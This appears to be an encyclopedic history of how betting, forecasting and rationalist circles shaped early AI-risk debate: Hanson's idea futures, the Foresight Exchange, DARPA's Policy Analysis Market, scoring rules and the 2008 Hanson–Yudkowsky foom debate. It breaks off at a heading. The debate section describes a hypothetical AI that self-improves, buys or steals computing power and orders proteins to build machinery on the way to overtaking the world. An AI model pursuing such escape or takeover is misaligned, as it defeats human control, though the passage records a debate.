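# How gambling, forecasting and rationalist communities shaped early AI risk discourse

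## The communities and the habits they shared

For most of the 1990s and 2000s, people argued mainly on mailing lists and blogs about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Laboratories, foundations and governments took up the question later. Many early participants also bet, traded or forecast, some for a living. They brought habits from those pursuits to the debate. They put percentages on events that had never happened, offered each other wagers, kept records of who had been right, and chose what to do by weighing payoffs by their probability.

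### An older worry

Worry about AI predates these communities. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about AI risk, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), starts with the English writer Samuel Butler, who in 1863 expected machines to gain supremacy over the world and urged people to destroy them. In 1951, Alan Turing thought that machines would at some stage take control. The statistician I. J. Good described how this might happen in 1959 and gave the idea its usual form in 1965. Gizmodo's extract from a book by James Barrat reprints the argument. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

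Good was also a leading Bayesian. He treated a probability as a degree of belief, which a person revises by a fixed rule, Bayes' theorem, as evidence comes in. Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, traces this outlook to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center where Good worked under Turing from 1941. To find the setting of a German cipher machine, Turing's section proposed a setting and worked out how much more likely an intercepted message was if that setting was right than if it was wrong. They took the logarithm of this ratio so that they could add up evidence instead of multiplying it. Evidence ten times more likely under one hypothesis than under its rival counted for 10 decibans, and two independent pieces of that strength counted for 20.

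According to Barrat, Good even gave the existence of God a small positive probability, so that he could learn from new data. For a Bayesian, no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Good reasoned similarly about machines. Muehlhauser quotes his 1970 argument that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous that people should start an association to think about it. Good didn't put a number on that chance, though the communities that followed him usually did.

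### The groups in order of appearance

The Extropians were futurists, at first mostly libertarian, who expected technology to remove the limits on human life and intelligence. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*, in the late summer of 1988. Ben Goertzel's essay *The Extropian Creed* puts the print run at 50 copies. Machine intelligence was one of many topics, along with life extension, space travel and copying minds into computers. An email list followed in 1991. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) describes it as perhaps more important than the group's conferences and lists Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg and Hal Finney among its more thoughtful regulars. Hanson, later an economics professor, writes in *Idea Futures* (1996) that in the fall of 1988 he conceived a plan for betting markets on scientific and other controversies. By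 March 1995 the British newspaper *The Observer* was calling him chief among the Extropian thinkers.

Muehlhauser credits the list with hundreds of discussions whose ideas Bostrom, Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed in public. This claim is hard to check for the early years because subscribers had agreed to keep their posts private, and the archive Muehlhauser collected and put online goes back only to 1996.

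Yudkowsky links the Extropians to the rationalists, the community that grew around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message on SL4, his mailing list about superintelligent AI and related subjects, to February 2000, and the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to July of that year. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky found that people on his list could not reason in ways he thought obvious, tried without success to teach them Bayes' theorem, and withdrew to work on AI safety alone. When that went too slowly, he set out to teach the reasoning skills he believed AI safety researchers would need. He and Hanson became the main writers of Overcoming Bias in November 2006. *A Brief History of LessWrong* describes the blog's theme as moving beliefs "closer to reality"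 despite biases such as overconfidence. Yudkowsky's posts there seeded LessWrong in early 2009.

Effective altruism took shape around 2011 as a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to find where money and work do the most good. Its members first applied this method to charities and careers, and many later ranked AI among the most important causes.

Poker professionals, sports bettors and quantitative traders (who trade on statistical models) joined these communities by several routes. Nate Silver played online poker before he built election forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz, now a prolific writer on AI, bet on sports. In a review of Silver's book about risk-takers, Mowshowitz recalls that Congress ended both careers by slipping gambling provisions into unrelated bills, and calls himself and Silver "classic cases of learning probability for gambling reasons". Sam Bankman-Fried was a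 trader, an effective altruist and, until his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, a major donor.

Forecasting researchers had their own academic tradition. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published a book on how accurately experts predict political events. His later tournaments identified superforecasters, people selected for their record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range questions. From the mid-2010s, public platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open let anyone build a forecasting record.

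The circle was small. Silver told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization in the effective altruism movement, that profiling 10 or 12 people would cover most of the intellectual history of effective altruism and rationalism. Bostrom, for example, was posting to the extropians list in 1997 and was among the first listed contributors to Overcoming Bias. This overlap helps explain how the habits spread. It also means that when an economist, a blogger and a grant-maker from these circles gave similar odds on an AI catastrophe, their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three independent people would have been.

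| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1988 | More and Morrow publish the first *Extropy*; Hanson conceives his betting markets |
| 1991 | The extropians mailing list opens |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky's SL4 list and the Singularity Institute begin |
| 2006 | Overcoming Bias begins |
| 2008–2011 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate how suddenly AI will overtake people |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky launches LessWrong |
| About 2011 | Effective altruism takes shape |
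| 2017–2026 | Public bets on the end of the world, beginning with one between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan |
| 2022 | Superforecasters and experts estimate existential risks in a tournament; FTX collapses |
| 2025 | AI systems reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on which Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had made rival predictions |

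### From odds to credences

A person's credence in a claim is their degree of belief in it, stated as a probability between 0 and 100%. People can state a probability they don't believe, so philosophers looked for behavior that would show what a person really believes. In "Truth and Probability", the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey defined a degree of belief by a person's willingness to take a bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* dates the paper to 1926.

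Suppose Ann stakes $20 against Ben's $80 that an AI system will pass a certain test by the end of next year, and the winner takes the whole $100. The implied probability of a bet is the credence at which its odds are fair, which equals one's own stake divided by the total stakes. For Ann that is 20/100, or 20%. If her credence is p, her expected gain in dollars is 80p − 20(1 − p) = 100p − 20, which is zero at 20%, positive above it and negative below it. If Ann takes the bet to make money, her credence is probably above 20%, and if Ben does, his credence that the system will pass is probably below 20%.

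A single accepted bet sets only a bound on a person's credence, meaning how probable they think an event is. To get an exact figure, the philosophers Rabinowicz and Eriksson describe a stricter test, in which the person must be willing to take either side of the bet at the same price. Their credence is then the price divided by the prize. A prediction market gives a similar figure for a crowd. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so if a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, one can read the price as a probability of 30%.

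However, a person's bets don't always reveal their beliefs. Someone who cannot afford to lose $20 may turn down a bet they think favorable. *The Next Swan*, an essay on LessWrong, explains that Ramsey measured stakes in units of personal value for his definition. Ann and Ben also need resolution criteria, the written rules that decide who has won, or they may end up arguing about what counted as passing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* records the objection that a bet's fair price measures the probability that the event happens *and* that someone pays the prize, rather than the probability of the event alone. The difference hardly matters for most bets, but it is critical for a bet on human extinction, because nobody who wins by predicting extinction can collect.

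### Calibration and scoring

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. When a well-calibrated person gives claims a 70% chance of being true, about 70% of them are. Calibration is a real skill, but a lazy forecaster can fake it by always giving the base rate. If some kind of event happens half the time, a person who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which cases are more likely than others.

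A scoring rule, a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known, catches this. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In both, lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores as follows, with two others for comparison (natural logarithms):

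| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

A forecaster who always says 50% has an average Brier score of 0.25. An equally well-calibrated forecaster who says 90% half the time and 10% the other half averages 0.09.

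Both rules are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their true credence. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they exaggerate to 90%, it worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and saying 50% also gives 0.25. Scoring by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper, because the same person would do best to say 100%.

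Two of the people behind this theory also belong to the history of AI. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the logarithmic score to a 1952 paper by Good, who also wrote about ultraintelligent machines. They find the first clear statement of what makes a scoring rule proper in a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, a founder of AI research. The rationalists took up the theory, and the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, teaches it on a reference page called *Scoring Rules*.

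The choice of scoring rule matters most for extreme forecasts. Someone who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The logarithmic score has no maximum, and someone who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic one.

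Neither rule helps much with rare events unless there are very many to score. One forecaster might give each of 100 independent events a 1% chance, while another gives each 0.1%. The chance that none of the events happens is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is. Seeing none happen therefore favors the second forecaster only modestly, although their forecasts differ by a factor of ten.

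### Four separate habits

"Thinking in probabilities" involves at least four habits, and a person can have any of them without the others. People inside and outside these communities tend to treat them as one.

The most common of these habits is stating credences, even on trivial matters. When a LessWrong reader asked in May 2013 when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* would appear, Muehlhauser answered with a 75% interval running from October 2013 to April 2014. In September he moved it to between March 2014 and June 2015. The book came out in July 2014, outside the first interval but within the second. People in the same circles also stated credences on much larger questions. Around 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* that he saw more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060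 and about two-thirds by 2100. A person's p(doom) is their credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

A forecaster who takes the outside view starts from how similar past cases turned out, such as how earlier predictions about AI fared. People can disagree about which past cases are similar. A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the details of the particular case, such as the growth of computing power. The two approaches can give very different answers.

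People who bet on their claims lose money when they are wrong. Betting also makes two people write down what they disagree about, which can be worth more than the money. A refusal to bet is harder to interpret, because the person may doubt their own claim, dislike the terms or not gamble.

Judging forecasters by their track records takes time and enough questions whose answers eventually become known. One correct forecast is weak evidence of skill, and a good record on elections or wars may not mean accurate forecasts about a technology with no close precedent.

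The last habit is choosing by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a donor can fund either a program that will certainly save 5 lives or research with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The research has an expected value of 10 lives, so the donor would fund it. If the true chance is 0.1%, the expected value is 1 life, and the donor would fund the program instead. The choice therefore depends on telling a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, and track records are least useful for distinguishing probabilities that small.

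A professional poker player practices all four habits in a single evening, and bad estimates soon cost money. Someone who estimates the chance that AI will end humanity can state a credence and act on expected value, but has no payout to wait for and no series of similar cases to score. Forecasters who wanted that feedback had to choose questions that would be settled sooner, such as what AI systems would be able to do by a given year.

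## Robin Hanson's plan to settle scientific questions by betting

In 1984 Robin Hanson left graduate study in physics and the philosophy of science to join a circle of technologists who looked forward to nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. Many of them had ties to Xanadu, a publishing project meant to let readers easily find every criticism of a text. By 1988 Hanson had doubts about Xanadu and began to think about betting instead. He developed the idea in his spare time while working as an AI researcher. He and his friends wanted a fairer contest partly because they expected people willing to risk money to back the group's views against "knee-jerk academic critics".

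### The complaint and the remedy

Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, complained that academics earn publications, grants and tenure by impressing other insiders now, whether or not their ideas later prove right. Reviewers risk nothing when they approve or reject a paper. A researcher who is right too early gains little, because being proved right later doesn't help someone who has already failed to get tenure. Hanson thought the damage was worst when a scientific question became political, because the media favor scientists who exaggerate and the public loses sight of what most experts believe. The journal *Social Epistemology* published the paper in 1995, along with comments from three professors.

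Hanson's remedy, "idea futures", was a set of betting markets on disputed scientific questions. Journalists and officials would treat the prices as the current expert consensus. Scientists would back their claims with at least token bets, and funders would subsidize markets on the questions they cared about. Anyone could trade, with or without a degree.

Hanson illustrated his plan with Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift most geologists dismissed for decades. Under the plan, Wegener could have offered a small bet on his theory at odds of 1 to 4, which implies a probability of 20%. Geologists who called the theory impossible would then have had to bet against him or leave that estimate unchallenged, so ignoring him would no longer have been enough to defeat him.

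### How the coupons work

One of Hanson's examples in *Extropy* in 1992 was the claim that a person would land on Mars by 2020. A bank takes $1 from a trader and issues two coupons, one that pays $1 if the claim is true and one that pays $1 if it is false. Exactly one coupon will pay, so the bank takes no risk, and it can invest the dollar and pay interest in the meantime. Anyone who holds both coupons can return them for $1.

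A trader who believes the claim sells the coupon against it and keeps the other. As in any prediction market, a price of 23 cents for the claim means a probability of about 23%. The bank's promise to exchange pairs keeps the two prices adding up to about $1. If the two coupons together cost only 95 cents, a trader can buy both, return them for $1 and make 5 cents.

The bank can split coupons further, into ones that pay only if two claims are both true. If "$1 if A" costs 40 cents and "$1 if both A and B" costs 10 cents, the prices imply a 25% chance of B if A happens. Traders could therefore forecast the effects of a decision as well as single events.

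Hanson added an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price at which it will buy or sell, so that trading would not depend on buyers and sellers turning up at the same moment. The program raises the price when a trader buys and lowers it when a trader sells. Whoever funds it expects to lose money to well-informed traders, and this loss pays them for their information.

Each coupon names the judges who will settle the claim and the date when they will do so. The judges' fee comes out of the value of the coupons, which gives traders a reason to sell beforehand, and Hanson expected traders to leave most markets before anyone had to judge. For small markets he proposed an "audit lottery". Suppose traders have $10 in a market, the judge charges $5, and the rules cap the fee at 10% of the pot. The $10 goes into a lottery with a one-in-five chance of returning $50. If it wins, 10%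 of the pot pays the judge. If it loses, the coupons are worthless and nobody needs a verdict.

### A trade in superscattering

Hanson told *Extropy* readers a story about Pat, an unpromising physics student who believes in "superscattering", a way of making neutrinos interact with crystals far more strongly than physicists think possible. His professor won't check the calculations, so Pat opens a market on the claim. He pays $100 to have judges confirm that they could settle it in 2013, $20 to the bank and $20 for a computerized market. He also puts $200 into a market maker that opens at 30%. Pat buys coupons for superscattering at about 30 cents, and other students buy coupons against it at about 70 cents.

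Hanson suggests a pricing rule for the market maker in the article's mathematical appendix. In a simplified form, the price is 1/(1 + e^(−n/k)), where n rises by one with each coupon for the claim that traders buy and falls by one with each that they sell back, and k is a constant that depends on the size of the subsidy. The larger k is, the more coupons a trader must buy to move the price by a given amount. A market maker that opens at 30% can lose at most k × ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2k, so Pat's $200 would support a k of about 166.

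If Pat then pushes the price from 30% to 40%, he buys about 73 coupons for $25.60, an average of 35 cents each. If superscattering is real, they pay about $73.40 and he gains $47.80. If it isn't, he loses his $25.60. The purchase is worthwhile if his credence is above 35%, and he should keep buying until the price reaches his credence. His gain or loss equals k times the change in the logarithmic score when a forecast moves from 30% to 40%. The market maker therefore pays each trader for improving on the previous trader's forecast and charges anyone who makes it worse.

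In the story, the price moves as follows:

| Date | Event | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 1992 | Pat opens the market | 30% |
| Mid-1990s | Bets trickle in | about 15% |
| 1998 | A senator asks why nobody is testing the idea, and the university quietly bets against it | 2% |
| Over the next year | Speculators hire graduate students to redo the calculations | 6% |
| Soon after | Pat's professor publishes a paper calling superscattering impossible | 1% |
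| Six months later | A student finds a flaw in the paper | 20% |
| 2005 | Experiments are under way | 70% |
| 2008 | Physicists regard the matter as nearly settled | 98% |

A coupon that Pat bought for 30 cents at the start would sell for about $2.70 in 2008, because the bank has paid 7% annual interest on the dollar behind it. He makes $700,000 on $20,000, partly because he bought some coupons for as little as 1 cent. He never gets an academic post, and another professor gets the credit for the discovery.

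The story makes Hanson's plan look good because its outsider turns out to be right. Most people who bet on a theory that every expert rejects would lose their money. Hanson accepted this and expected true cranks to subsidize more sensible traders.

### AI claims in the first markets

Hanson's plan included questions about AI from the start. The *Extropy* article opens with questions its readers might want answered, including whether cryonics is feasible, when people will be able to copy minds into computers, and "When will A.I.s be bucking for my job?" Hanson told readers that existing institutions had often treated such subjects unfairly, and that perhaps only people as dissatisfied as his readers would build the markets.

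In 1994 David McFadzean, an *Extropy* subscriber, showed the article to an informal discussion group that met at a university bar in Calgary. Two members, Sean Morgan and Mark James, took up the appeal by building a play-money version for the World Wide Web, which they announced on the extropians mailing list on September 23. By Hanson's account, it had about 30 users within a month and over 600 by the following April. It became the Foresight Exchange, which Hanson called the first general betting game on the web and the first to let users add their own claims.

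The journalist Arar (1995) reported in *On-line users bullish about futures market of punditry* that about 1,200 players were trading some 150 claims. Each player received $50 of play money a week, and posting a new claim cost $50. The claim that Bill Clinton would be re-elected last traded at 36 cents, and the claim that someone would launch a real-money version was priced at 81 cents. Duane Hewitt, one of the organizers, said the game might not be the greatest predictor but responded well to news. Hanson told Arar that the odds were often off, but not terribly.

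Researchers later judged the game more favorably. Pennock and colleagues, in *The Power of Play*, concluded that prices on the Foresight Exchange were reliable indicators of uncertain events. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers, Pennock and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, described earlier findings that both play-money and real-money markets were remarkably accurate. Hanson had expected real-money markets to do much better than play-money ones.

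The organizers failed to turn the game into a business, but Kittlitz (1999), in *Status of Idea Futures Project*, reported that the same software had run a market for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology. Members bet real money there, which the organizers invested in a stock index fund. After a discussion of AI at the 2000 gathering, they added two claims. The Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) gives the prices as ranges, from the highest offer to buy to the lowest offer to sell:

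| Claim | Price in 2000 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first intelligence in a computer will be an upload, a copy of a particular brain | 52–55% | Almost certainly false |
| Someone will upload a mind before 2030 | 20–60% | Open, and nobody has come close |
| World economic output will double between 2025 and 2030 | 25–50% | Open, but needs growth of about 15% a year |
| Someone will win the Feynman Grand Prize, for feats of nanotechnology, by 2010 | 25–30% | False |
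| The same by 2015 | 40–50% | False |
| The same by 2020 | 65–75% | False |

Members thought it slightly more likely than not that machine intelligence would begin with a scanned brain. Developers instead built AI by training programs on data, so a judge would have to define intelligence very strictly to leave that claim open. The midpoints of the three price ranges on the Feynman prize have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. All three bets concern the same event, so they can't show that the market was poor in general. However, they fit Hanson's 1996 remark that the play-money markets' odds were often too optimistic. Betting could correct individual mistakes but was less likely to correct an enthusiasm that nearly all the traders shared.

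### Objections and replies

Hanson answered more than thirty objections in the 1990 paper, and several of his answers held up better than others.

A market price is not very informative if hardly anyone trades. Hanson pointed out that two people making a bet are already a very thin market. His main answer, in *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?* (Hanson 1995), was a subsidized market maker, which he described as a kind of "information prize". A researcher who learns something new can trade with this program and profit even if nobody else joins. Experience supports both the concern and his answer. The 20–60% range on uploading gave members very little information. In a later trial of a more complicated market without this kind of market maker, a dozen students made only about a dozen trades over a few days. When Hanson's team then tested new designs in the laboratory, six traders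 set 255 prices in five minutes, and a market maker gave the most accurate results.

One objection to Hanson's plan is that many scientific disputes, unlike horse races, have no clear winner. Hanson replied that evidence eventually settles most scientific questions well enough to settle a bet, and that traders should prefer claims close to direct observation. People who wrote well-worded claims could earn royalties, and judges could declare a question too vague to decide. He conceded that questions about religion, morals and the nature of consciousness would be harder to settle. The claim about the first intelligence in a computer has the same weakness, because people who agree on every observable fact about a machine may still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

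Hanson argued that traders would not have to wait decades for a question to be settled. They could sell their coupons as opinion moved, just as people in their fifties buy forty-year bonds because they can sell them at any time. He admitted that this was only a partial answer. Little news arrives each year on a slow question, so traders earn little by studying it, and a wealthy trader can hold the price at a false level until others give up. Traders may also doubt that the bank will survive. He thought few people would bet that nuclear war will destroy most of civilization, or that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, even if they believed it. People later predicted similar extremes for AI, so Hanson had recognized at the outset that markets would work badly on the largest questions.

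A rich company could try to manipulate the market by buying coupons to push the price its way. Hanson replied that this would offer easy profits to anyone who knew better, including the company's own employees. In his superscattering story, though, the university holds the price down for a while, and Pat profits only because speculators notice and he can wait. A trader might also cause harm to win a bet, for instance by killing someone whose lifespan is the subject of a market. Hanson thought this hardly mattered for facts about nature, which nobody can change, and that regulators might limit who could bet, and how much, on the rare dangerous claim.

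Hanson conceded that science betting was illegal almost everywhere except Britain. He argued that lawmakers had also treated life insurance and commodity futures as gambling until their advocates won exemptions. A US market could in principle seek approval from the federal futures regulator, but Hanson wrote that this required an expensive review and a physical trading pit. The law was the main reason the Calgary game used play money. Real-money exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket came much later.

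Hanson claimed that markets should predict at least as well as any rival method, because traders could profit from a better forecast until the price matched it. This only works if traders can see the better forecast and have enough money to act on it. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* describes later evidence against the claim, from a forecasting tournament in which researchers used statistical algorithms to combine teams' probability estimates and got more accurate forecasts than the market's. Hanson wrote in 1995 that it was an open question whether his markets would be worth their cost compared with other ways of funding research.

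He also proposed a social norm that needed no bank or judges. Under it, people who disputed the consensus would expect to be asked whether they had bet on their view. He answered the complaint that this would make cautious people look insincere by saying that nearly anyone could risk $10 a year. He exempted people who were only suggesting an idea. In the *Extropy* article, Hanson reported that people became noticeably more careful about exactly what they were claiming when someone challenged them to bet. Two people could get that benefit from a private wager, which is much easier to arrange than a market, and participants in the later AI debate made many such wagers.

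### The Policy Analysis Market

Hanson's ideas reached the US government through DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for speculative research, which began funding prediction markets in 2001. According to Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, his team and a company called Net Exchange planned for traders to forecast military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries every quarter, as well as US involvement there. Traders would also forecast wider totals, such as US military casualties and Western deaths from terrorism. The team most wanted forecasts of combinations of events, such as how withdrawing US troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and in neighboring countries.

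The team had $50,000 to subsidize its market maker, so it limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars. It planned to begin on September 1, 2003, with a hundred testers, each given $100 to trade, and to open the market to the public in January 2004.

On July 28, two senators accused the Pentagon of preparing to let people bet on terrorist attacks. The secretary of defense cancelled the program the next morning. SourceWatch's *Policy Analysis Market* quotes his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, telling senators that the agency's staff may have become "too imaginative". Hanson says nobody in Congress asked the team members whether the accusation was true or whether they could drop the offending parts.

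Hanson calls the accusation false, and none of the main questions concerned individual attacks. But the senators had some grounds for it. The project's website showed the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as sample questions, and DARPA had described the wider program to Congress using the example of predicting a biological attack on Israel. Forrest Nelson, who worked with another group in the program, later said that his group had wanted a market on terrorist attacks. Nextgov's *Is there a future for futures trading?* (2004) reports that the group wanted to limit this market to a few traders from the intelligence agencies, where the public would not have known about it.

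The program probably ended so quickly both because people found the betting distasteful and because it belonged to an office run by John Poindexter. That office was already in trouble over a plan to search databases for signs of terrorism. The Senate had voted that summer to cut off the office's money on privacy grounds, so few officials had much reason to defend a small experiment inside it.

The outcry also had little to do with whether such markets work. A week and a half later, IEEE Spectrum's *Toward A Bettor Future* (2003) pointed out that similar markets had generally had excellent track records. Hanson had prepared replies to objections about accuracy, manipulation and even murder for profit. His long list did not include the objection that proved decisive, which was that many people would find it offensive for anyone to profit from correctly forecasting other people's deaths.

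## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, 2008 to 2011

In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about whether one AI project could improve its own program so fast that it outpaced the rest of the world. Rationalists call this a "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and includes a transcript of a live debate the two held in 2011.

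Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that somebody should already be working out how to make it friendly. Hanson expected people to get there first by scanning human brains and running them as software ("emulations"), while Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI directly. They disagreed most about how suddenly an AI would become powerful. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and he understood Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

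Competitors, customers and courts have time to restrain a dangerous AI system if many systems improve together. But if one system overtakes everybody within weeks, nobody can correct it, so its programmers must have given it the right values beforehand.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky began with what he called optimization, the ability to find rare good designs among a vast number of useless ones. Human engineers do this faster than evolution does. They improve their tools and their science, but they still work with the brain that evolution gave them. An AI that could rewrite its own code would not have this limit, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next.

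Yudkowsky used Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, to show how feedback changes the shape of a growth curve. If computer speed doubles with every 18 months of research, and the researchers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that 4.5, so the whole series takes less than 36 months. In his notation, t is calendar time, y is the research time that the programs have experienced, and dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant, so y goes to infinity as t approaches C. Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic because physics limits computation.

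Growth could still stall if each improvement were harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky argued against this by comparing humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet chimpanzees do no science. He inferred that evolution had not met sharply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, and saw no reason for them to begin at the human level. He also saw room for improvement, since human reasoning has many known flaws and neurons fire about 200 times a second, while a processor of the time ran at two billion cycles a second.

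He therefore expected a threshold below which an AI would be too weak to improve itself much and above which it would improve rapidly. He thought a takeoff at a comfortable human pace was unlikely, because the range from a week (about 10^15 processor steps) to a century (about 10^19) is a narrow part of the scale of possible speeds. He added that his argument would work equally well with a takeoff lasting two years.

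Finally, he thought one project would cross the threshold alone. AI teams at the time mostly wrote their own code and borrowed little from each other. He pictured a "brain in a box in a basement" that would absorb human knowledge from the internet, buy or steal computing power, and order custom proteins by email to start building its own machinery.

### Hanson's argument

Hanson opened by asking readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists considering a company called UberTool. The company has a set of tools that are good at improving each other, and it plans to keep them to itself until it can take over the world. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

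The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, far ahead of nearly everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson asked what odds someone could reasonably have given that team of taking over the world. He argued that it failed because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

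Hanson thought a mind was like New York City, which is powerful because of the many particular things in it. A new city in the desert with a better street plan would not draw many people away. Twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's power would multiply it by about a million, but Hanson thought that was nowhere near enough to overtake the world. He argued that humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees because language let them accumulate culture, which other species could not copy. Rival AI teams, however, can copy each other. Employees change jobs, researchers go to conferences, and firms adopt common standards, so a lead in one place seldom lasts.

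Hanson also distrusted the growth equations, because in a real economy dozens of factors speed each other up and the total still usually grows at a steady exponential rate. He compared Yudkowsky to a start-up that finds many mathematical models in which its sales explode and tells investors that even a 0.1% chance of billions justifies investing. Few such start-ups ever earn billions, however many models allow it. Hanson, who used expected value himself, was warning that a large enough prize can make almost any invented probability look worth acting on.

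In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, a review of the book, the statistician Haggstrom (2013) found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing overall but doubted that he had fully answered the Engelbart example. Writing might take up 2% of a researcher's time, so a better word processor can't speed up research much. An AI's own thinking might make up 90% of the work, but even making that thinking instantaneous would speed up the work at most tenfold, unless the AI also found ways around the delays in the other 10%.

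At the rematch, Hanson described a scenario that he thought relatively unlikely but that would make him share more of Yudkowsky's fear. An emulated brain would do nothing useful until the scan and the model were good enough, and then it would work as well as a person. If computing were already cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run a great many copies at once.

### Which past cases count

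Within days the two were arguing less about AI than about how anyone could predict its course. Hanson took the outside view, reasoning from a history of steady growth broken by a few sudden accelerations: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. He projected from their timing and size that another would come within roughly a century, after which the world economy would double every week to month instead of about every fifteen years. But the gains from each transition had spread more widely than those from the one before. Humans displaced their rivals, farmers partly displaced their neighbors and partly taught them, and the regions that industrialized first never came close to owning everything.

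Yudkowsky answered that the outside view works when the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, as when past building delays are used to predict the next one. For something new, he argued, people only end up arguing about which old cases are similar. He preferred what he called the weak inside view, which means thinking through the causes and trusting only the conclusions they strongly favor. Moore's law, he argued, depends on engineers who think at human speed, so the trend shouldn't be extended to a time when engineers think a million times faster. If he had to name precedents, he chose the first self-copying molecule and the human mind, both of which had taken over completely.

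Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had made up these categories himself, whereas thousands of economists had tested theirs for decades. He also tried to check Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the process of optimization matter most, the great accelerations should coincide with events such as the arrival of cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson found that perhaps two of the five most dramatic events in the early fossil record fitted, and he argued that writing could hardly have caused farming, since few people could write. Yudkowsky replied that fossils and population figures are poor measures of how fast good designs accumulate. That may be true, but it left him with little data to support his confidence.

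Yudkowsky had an equally good reply, which was that Hanson's own work did not meet his standards. In an unpublished 1998 manuscript, Hanson had modeled an economy whose machine workers became cheaper but never smarter or faster than people. No economist had tested that model on real machine workers either. Yudkowsky suspected that Hanson was calling ideas untested when he disliked their conclusions.

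The outside view also supported Hanson's position less than he seemed to think. Haggstrom thought the growth series was too short to extrapolate, with too little explanation of why it should continue. Hanson himself put the probability that it would not continue roughly as before at between 1/4 and 1/2. His estimate of under 1% for a sudden takeover by one AI therefore implies that such a takeover accounts for at most a small fraction of that probability, which the growth series can't establish. His case rested mainly on what economists know about how innovations arise and spread, which is a stronger argument but also one about causes. In 2013, after Yudkowsky had complained of "reference class tennis", Hanson described past transitions as a "useful, if weak" guide.

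### Aumann's theorem

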